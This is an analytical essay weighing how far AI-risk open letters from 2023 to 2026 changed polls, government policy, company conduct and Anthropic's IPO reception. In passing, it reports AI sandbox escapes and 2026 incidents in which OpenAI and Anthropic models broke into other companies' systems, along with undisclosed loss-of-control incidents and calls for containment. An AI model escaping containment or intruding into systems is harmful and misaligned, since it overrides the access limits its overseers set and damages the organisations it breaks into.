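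Coxon's warning may have drawn a large audience partly because he gave something up. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of its technology. His departure answers the suspicion that warnings are marketing better than a signature does, since an employee who signs a letter keeps their job and shares. But Leike and Sharma also left their jobs, and their posts reached a small fraction of Coxon's audience, so sacrifice cannot be the whole explanation.

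Colleagues also backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and that the company did "not yet have a plan" for making superintelligence safe. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, agreed with Coxon's account. They spoke up after one person had, much as in Granovetter's threshold model, but without an organiser or a list of names. The July letter may have made this easier by showing employees how many of their colleagues were worried, but this is only a guess, since none of the three gave it as a reason.

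Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. Three separate opinion trackers showed the public turning against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, one poll found that 64% of Americans opposed building them rapidly and 77% were worried about electricity prices. Many people were therefore already angry with the AI industry when Coxon posted. This fits the argument by Trippenbach and colleagues that concrete, local worries mobilise people, but it also qualifies their conclusion, because a message about extinction did hold people's attention once they had a grievance of that kind.

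Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. Chance can decide which post starts the process. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. The same is true of a long list of signatories if many signed because others had.

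A week after Coxon's post, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that the heads of leading AI companies had also added to the surge of attention by calling for a slowdown. Open letters on independent evaluators and on containing dangerous systems followed in September and October. The public was already alarmed by then, so we can learn very little from that autumn's polls about what the letters achieved.

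Several of these polls found widespread fear. In a Politico poll described in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), most Americans believed that AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) put the share who saw at least a moderate risk at about two thirds. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, though people were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others. The same poll found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

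Quinnipiac's 73% can't be compared directly with the 46% who were concerned about AI ending the human race in YouGov's spring 2023 poll, because being concerned about a possible threat is a weaker claim than being concerned about the end of humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a better comparison over the same period. Concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

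Liberals and conservatives lived through the same letters, sandbox escapes and viral resignation, so none of these had a uniform effect on the public. The Future of Life Institute has tried to win over the right, but eleven months after Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the superintelligence statement, conservatives were no more worried than in 2023. There is no sign that such allies raised conservatives' concern, though it might have fallen without them.

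## What governments and companies did after the letters

A minister or a chief executive can act on an open letter without waiting for public opinion to change. Organisers often say that this has happened. Their evidence comes in four grades, from the result they most want to the weakest sign of influence:

1. Met: a government or company did what the signatories asked.
2. Cited: officials quoted or named the letter in a document or speech.
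3. Credited: officials or executives said that the letter influenced them.
4. Followed: something like the demand happened later, and only the order of events connects it to the letter.

When a government or company does what a letter asked, that is weak evidence of the letter's influence unless somebody also cited or credited it, because the same thing might have happened anyway. Citations are easy to check, but politicians like to quote scientists in support of decisions they have already made, as the European Parliament did with the weapons letters in 2018. Crediting a letter comes closest to showing that it caused a decision, although people can be wrong about what influenced them. For most of the events that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed six months after the pause letter, the only link to the letter is that they happened after it.

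| Letter | Was the demand met? | Best documented link |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No | Twelve members of the European Parliament cited it and partly credited it |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Partly, for a few months | Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen quoted it in speeches |
| Letters for a California safety bill, 2024 | No | A narrower law followed a year later |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | No | Only the order of events |
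| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No | Only the order of events |
| Letter on independent evaluators, September 2026 | Partly, before the letter came out | Several companies had already made pledges |
| Letter on containment, October 2026 | No | Canada's AI minister had already suggested a similar body |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, November 2026 | It contains no specific demand | Anthropic defended its record in general terms |

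### No pause in 2023

None of the leading AI companies paused. In May 2023, during the six months the letter had proposed for a pause, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4. In December it reported that the largest version had beaten the best published results on 30 of 32 standard tests. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, released the first chatbot from his own AI company in November 2023. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had said in the week of the letter that he did not see how companies could carry out a pause without involving governments. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything.

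In April, OpenAI's Sam Altman complained that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly described the company as training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said. In May he told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start within six months, and GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025. If Altman was right, OpenAI rejected the letter but still held off on its next major model for about as long as the signatories wanted. However, OpenAI had also left more than six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it, before any letter existed. A gap of this length was therefore normal for the company, and the letter may not have caused it. Altman also said that OpenAI was doing other work on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues, and the signatories would probably have wanted some of that to stop too.

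The pause letter's smaller demands, including outside audits, watermarks and government tracking of large training runs, had more success. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models before release and would develop watermarks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any training run of more than 10^26 calculations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The promises and the order came after the letter, but many researchers had been asking for the same measures for years.

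### Brussels and Washington

The pause letter's clearest influence was on the European Parliament, which was still working out its position on the EU's AI Act, a bill the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. On 17 April 2023, twelve members who worked on the bill published their own open letter. They disagreed with the pause letter's more alarmist statements but accepted its core message, that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised rules designed for foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. They also asked President Biden and Commission President von der Leyen to call a world summit on AI.

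In June the European Parliament voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text that put duties on the makers of foundation models. Under the final Act of 2024, regulators presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. FLI had suggested the same type of threshold for the pause. But EU member states had agreed in December 2022, more than three months before the letter, that the law should cover general-purpose AI, and FLI had lobbied for this in Brussels since 2021. The letter did not give the twelve members of Parliament the idea, but it gave them a reason to move faster and some public support for doing so.

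The documented link between the pause letter and Washington is one exchange at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, where Altman and Gary Marcus testified. When the pause came up, Marcus said the signatories wanted to stop one kind of training run and did not oppose AI research in general. Altman said the letter framed the issue wrongly. He thought audits and safety standards mattered more, and he did not know what companies would do after the six months. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, thought the rest of the world would not pause. The senators had clearly noticed the letter, but the hearing let the head of the leading company argue against it. Altman proposed a licensing agency instead, which Congress did not create that year.

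A politician's praise for an open letter is not enough to show that the letter changed policy, because officials sometimes credit less likely influences too. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, and that it had given him plenty more to worry about. Biden signed his executive order on AI a few months later, but few people would conclude that the film caused it.

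### London and the Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023. The government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Six days later all three men signed the extinction statement, and Sunak responded that the government was "looking very carefully at this". On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. That month his government also chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter, to lead its new AI taskforce.

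On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full in a speech. He used it to show that experts took the most extreme risks seriously, but told his audience not to lose sleep over them and said he would not rush to regulate. At Bletchley Park, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, then signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not mention extinction or any letter.

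The signatories of the extinction statement had asked governments to make the risk a global priority, and for two days in November it was near the top of an international agenda. No other AI letter of 2023 came so close to achieving its aim. But Sunak had heard the same warning from the three executives before they signed. They would have had access to him without the statement, though he could not have quoted more than a hundred AI professors who agreed with them. He seems to have used the statement mainly to justify the summit to other people.

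Two other leaders used the statement in a similar way. On 12 June António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that scientists had compared the danger to nuclear war and that the world must take their warnings seriously. In September von der Leyen read the sentence to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change. The statement probably succeeded with politicians partly because its 22 words fit easily into a speech and quoting them doesn't commit a politician to any particular policy.

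### A yes-or-no decision in California

A letter's effect is easiest to judge when one named person has to accept or refuse its demand by a fixed date. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote in support of it in August, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies did the same in September. OpenAI and several members of Congress wrote against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

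Exactly a year later Newsom signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In the meantime he had asked a group of academics for a report on the subject, and the bill's sponsor drew on their recommendations. The supporters' letters may have kept attention on the subject, but the report's influence on the law is better documented. The academics had an advantage over any letter-writer because the governor had asked for their advice.

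### The two calls of 2025

Maria Ressa announced the call for red lines at the UN on 22 September 2025. Two days later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. By early December 2026, weeks before the signatories' deadline, governments had not agreed on any red lines, and the UN weapons talks had just put off a decision until 2028. The General Assembly had set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in August 2025, but neither can prohibit anything.

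The phrase "red lines" became prominent in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to drop two limits from its contract. The limits ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, both of which the signatories had suggested as examples of red lines. Employees of Google and OpenAI asked for similar limits at their own companies, and Senator Adam Schiff proposed a bill to write Anthropic's limits into law. However, diplomats have talked about red lines for decades, and the dispute was over a contract that Anthropic had negotiated for itself, so it would probably have gone the same way if Ressa had not spoken.

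The superintelligence statement of October 2025 had even less visible effect on governments. Seven weeks after it came out, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI, which pushed policy in the opposite direction. On 6 November 2025, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. This resembles one of the statement's two conditions, but OpenAI was writing about deploying such systems, while the signatories wanted to prohibit developing them. OpenAI had also held roughly this position since 2023, when it set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence.

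### Independent evaluators and containment

By September 2026 the demands were more specific. More than 100 experts called for independent evaluators inside every leading AI company. Several of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already pledged to admit them, according to Vennavally-Rao, so the letter could not have caused those pledges. The signatories wanted the remaining companies to do the same, and they wanted evaluators to examine how companies train, deploy and oversee their models, as well as any incidents of harm.

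David Duvenaud, who once led a team on alignment evaluations at Anthropic, said that OpenAI had not disclosed all of its loss-of-control incidents. He also said that evaluators would need protection from retaliation, deep access to what was happening and freedom from political capture. A company can invite evaluators in without meeting any of these conditions, so the terms of each arrangement will be a better measure of the letter's effect than the number of pledges. The groups that organised the letter do this kind of testing themselves, and would gain influence, and probably more work, if companies agreed. That is no reason to reject the idea, since accountants who support audits benefit in the same way.

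The scientists who wrote about containment in October urged organisations that build or test models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strict containment at once, and to keep such models off external networks at first. They asked governments meanwhile to set up the international body and its register of incidents. Reuters noted that six companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures a month earlier, and that the accord had no formal means of enforcement. The scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough.

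The official views reported alongside the letter predated it, so they were not replies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters on the previous Friday that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. On the Sunday, the Trump administration lifted its block on American labs giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested a "technology stability board" about two weeks before the letter. According to Riehl, the board would regulate the testing and release of models as well as collect incident reports, so it would do more than the scientists asked for.

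If governments do create such a board, its details may show whether the letter mattered. Anybody alarmed by that summer's incidents could have thought of an international body, but a register of every containment failure, eventually made public, is a more distinctive proposal. The scientists will have a better claim to influence if officials adopt the register than if they adopt only Solomon's outline.

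### "Not a safe AI company"

*The MisAnthropic Statement* went online on Wednesday 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. About 430 people had signed it by Thursday evening, according to Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026).

The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing towards the very thing it warns against, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. They also say Anthropic has used its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. They conclude that the company is recklessly seeking power while claiming to act for everyone's benefit, and that people should refuse to go along with it.

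Much of the supporting evidence comes from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes a September essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". A month later, the company disclosed in its filing for investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of its own code, and warned that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, according to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which led the statement.

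The lobbying charge is more debatable. In October someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said that policymakers had wanted to see its ideas in legal form, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a company shows what it is asking for when it circulates a bill. He worried most that the bill would override so many state laws that it might be no better than passing nothing.

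The signatories are unusually mixed. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) identified safety researchers, open-source advocates, AI ethicists and people who want AI built as fast as possible among them. They include both David Krueger, who had suggested the one-sentence extinction statement, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who had attacked that statement as the product of a dangerous ideology. The law professor Laurence Tribe, the psychologist Steven Pinker and three winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, also signed.

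The statement's careful wording allowed people with conflicting views to sign it. Someone who thinks Anthropic weakened safety bills can agree that it lobbied for "self-serving regulation", and so can someone who thinks it wants rules that would crush open-source competitors, though the two would vote in opposite ways on most bills. Some signatories run AI companies and might gain if a rival's reputation suffered. The Future of Life Institute, an ally of the organisers, quoted a sentence in its announcement about curbing Anthropic's political influence that does not appear in the published statement.

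Anthropic's public defence was general. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development can succeed commercially. This was not a reply to the statement and did not address the pledges or the draft bill. It rests on the familiar argument that other companies will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have a careful one in front.

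Nate Soares, who signed, addressed that reasoning in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He admitted that he did not know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your rivals. But he thought that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He complained that Amodei had dodged a television interviewer's question about whether AI could kill all humans.

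The case against the statement is that it doesn't compare Anthropic with other AI companies. Three weeks before it appeared, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, praised the company's bold stands and relatively strong safety culture, but wrote that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the moment requires. An engineer choosing between two employers needs to know which is less dangerous, and "not a safe AI company" does not help if no company is safe. The signatories say they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. That supports a charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went further and told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

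The statement may also discourage other executives from speaking candidly about AI risk. Its signatories could quote Amodei's warnings against him because he had published them, and an executive who had never mentioned extinction would have been much harder to accuse.

### Why the share price is a poor test

The next day Anthropic completed the largest share offering on record, raising more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The company was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading. Nolan reported on 28 November that its value had slipped closer to $1 trillion, but by 4 December, according to Fortune, the shares stood about 45% above the offer price. Depending on the date chosen, the share price could be used to argue either that investors ignored the statement or that it worked.

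Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share price by comparing the price just before and just after the news, then subtracting the change in similar companies' share prices over the same period. Nobody can do this here, because Anthropic's shares had no market price on the day the statement appeared. Its bankers had also spent weeks collecting orders by then. Even with a market price, a small effect would be impossible to detect when a company's market value can swing by hundreds of billions of dollars in a fortnight.

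Investors also learned little new from the statement. Anthropic had already warned them in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that the company also expected its views on safety to attract political hostility. Some investors may have taken the main accusation as good news, since a company that leads the race to self-improving AI could make enormous profits before anything goes wrong.

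A share price measures what investors expect to earn. The signatories wanted people to stop trusting Anthropic on safety, and the people who matter most for that are legislators who ask it for advice and researchers who might work there. A fall in job applications from safety researchers, or a committee that stopped inviting its staff, would be better evidence of an effect than the share price. Even then, it would be hard to separate the statement's effect from that of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the shares began trading.

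### Incidents, models, voters and lobbyists

The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 are the most obvious alternative explanation for official action that year. An OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models got into those of three companies. The October letter responded to these incidents, and governments would have had to respond to them even without a letter.

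The 2023 letters are more likely to have had independent influence, because no comparable incident had happened before them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed people, but neither had broken into anything, so politicians relied more on experts' predictions than they would by 2026, when they could read incident reports.

More capable models can also directly change what companies do. Amodei and his colleagues knew without a letter that Claude was writing most of their code. Voters' growing hostility to data centres, which had more to do with electricity bills than extinction, gave politicians another reason to act.

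Lobbying mostly pushed for weaker rules. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The final AI Act kept some binding rules. If the pause letter helped members of the Parliament resist the lobbying, its effect was to prevent a change, which would not show up in a search for new policies in the months after the letter. The lack of visible results is therefore weaker evidence against the letters' influence than it seems.

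### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's perplexity figures and offered to work together, though he thought the measure would be easy to game.

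The proposal resembles several letters. The pause letter called for companies to develop shared safety rules, and the superintelligence statement called for proof of control before anyone went further. In 2023 Altman objected that nobody knew what would happen when a six-month pause ended. Limits that depend on safeguards avoid this problem because they have no end date.

The most direct link is to the employees' letter of July 2026 about pacing AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it and also suggested using perplexity. But he may have both signed the letter and helped with the proposal because he thought AI was advancing too fast. In that case the letter was an early sign of opinion inside OpenAI and did not cause the proposal.

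Companies' discussions of a slowdown were also well advanced by September. Amodei had published his essay, and a group of plaintiffs had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged secret agreement to slow down. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the plaintiffs' claim that the agreement had harmed paying subscribers. Competition law gives companies a strong reason to discuss limits openly and seek government approval, and the July signatories had asked the US government for support. The letter may therefore have given OpenAI useful cover without being the source of the idea. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look responsible twelve days after a thousand people began calling its main rival unsafe. Unless Altman or Brockman names a letter as an influence, it is known only that OpenAI's proposal came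 after the letters.

### Whether frequent letters lose force

Hinton signed the September letter and, 25 days later, the October one. He and Bengio had already signed many earlier warnings. In theory, each extra signature from the same person should be weaker evidence of danger. If a scientist signs 90% of letters about serious dangers and 75% of letters about minor ones, that scientist's signature multiplies the odds that a danger is serious by only 1.2 (90 divided by 75). The signature of a colleague who signs 30% of the first kind and 3% of the second multiplies the odds by ten. Readers can't know these percentages, but they can notice when the same names keep appearing.

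There is little evidence on whether repeated letters put scientists off signing. The pause letter launched with about 1,100 names, the superintelligence statement with about 800 and the October letter with about 400. These counts are hard to compare because the first two were open to celebrities and business leaders, while the October letter came from scientists. *The MisAnthropic Statement* gained more than 1,000 signatories in under a week, at the end of a year with many letters. In environmental science, about 1,700 scientists signed a "warning to humanity" in 1992, and more than 15,000 signed a second one in 2017. Repetition did not put scientists off signing in that case, though the warnings were 25 years apart and greenhouse gas emissions rose between them.

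Researchers could test this more directly by telling some participants about five earlier letters with the same leading signatories, telling the others about none, and then showing everyone the same new letter. If the first group took the new letter less seriously, that would be evidence of fatigue among ordinary readers. Officials might react differently, since they can return to a letter when they need it. Sunak quoted the extinction statement five months after it came out, when few people were searching for it.
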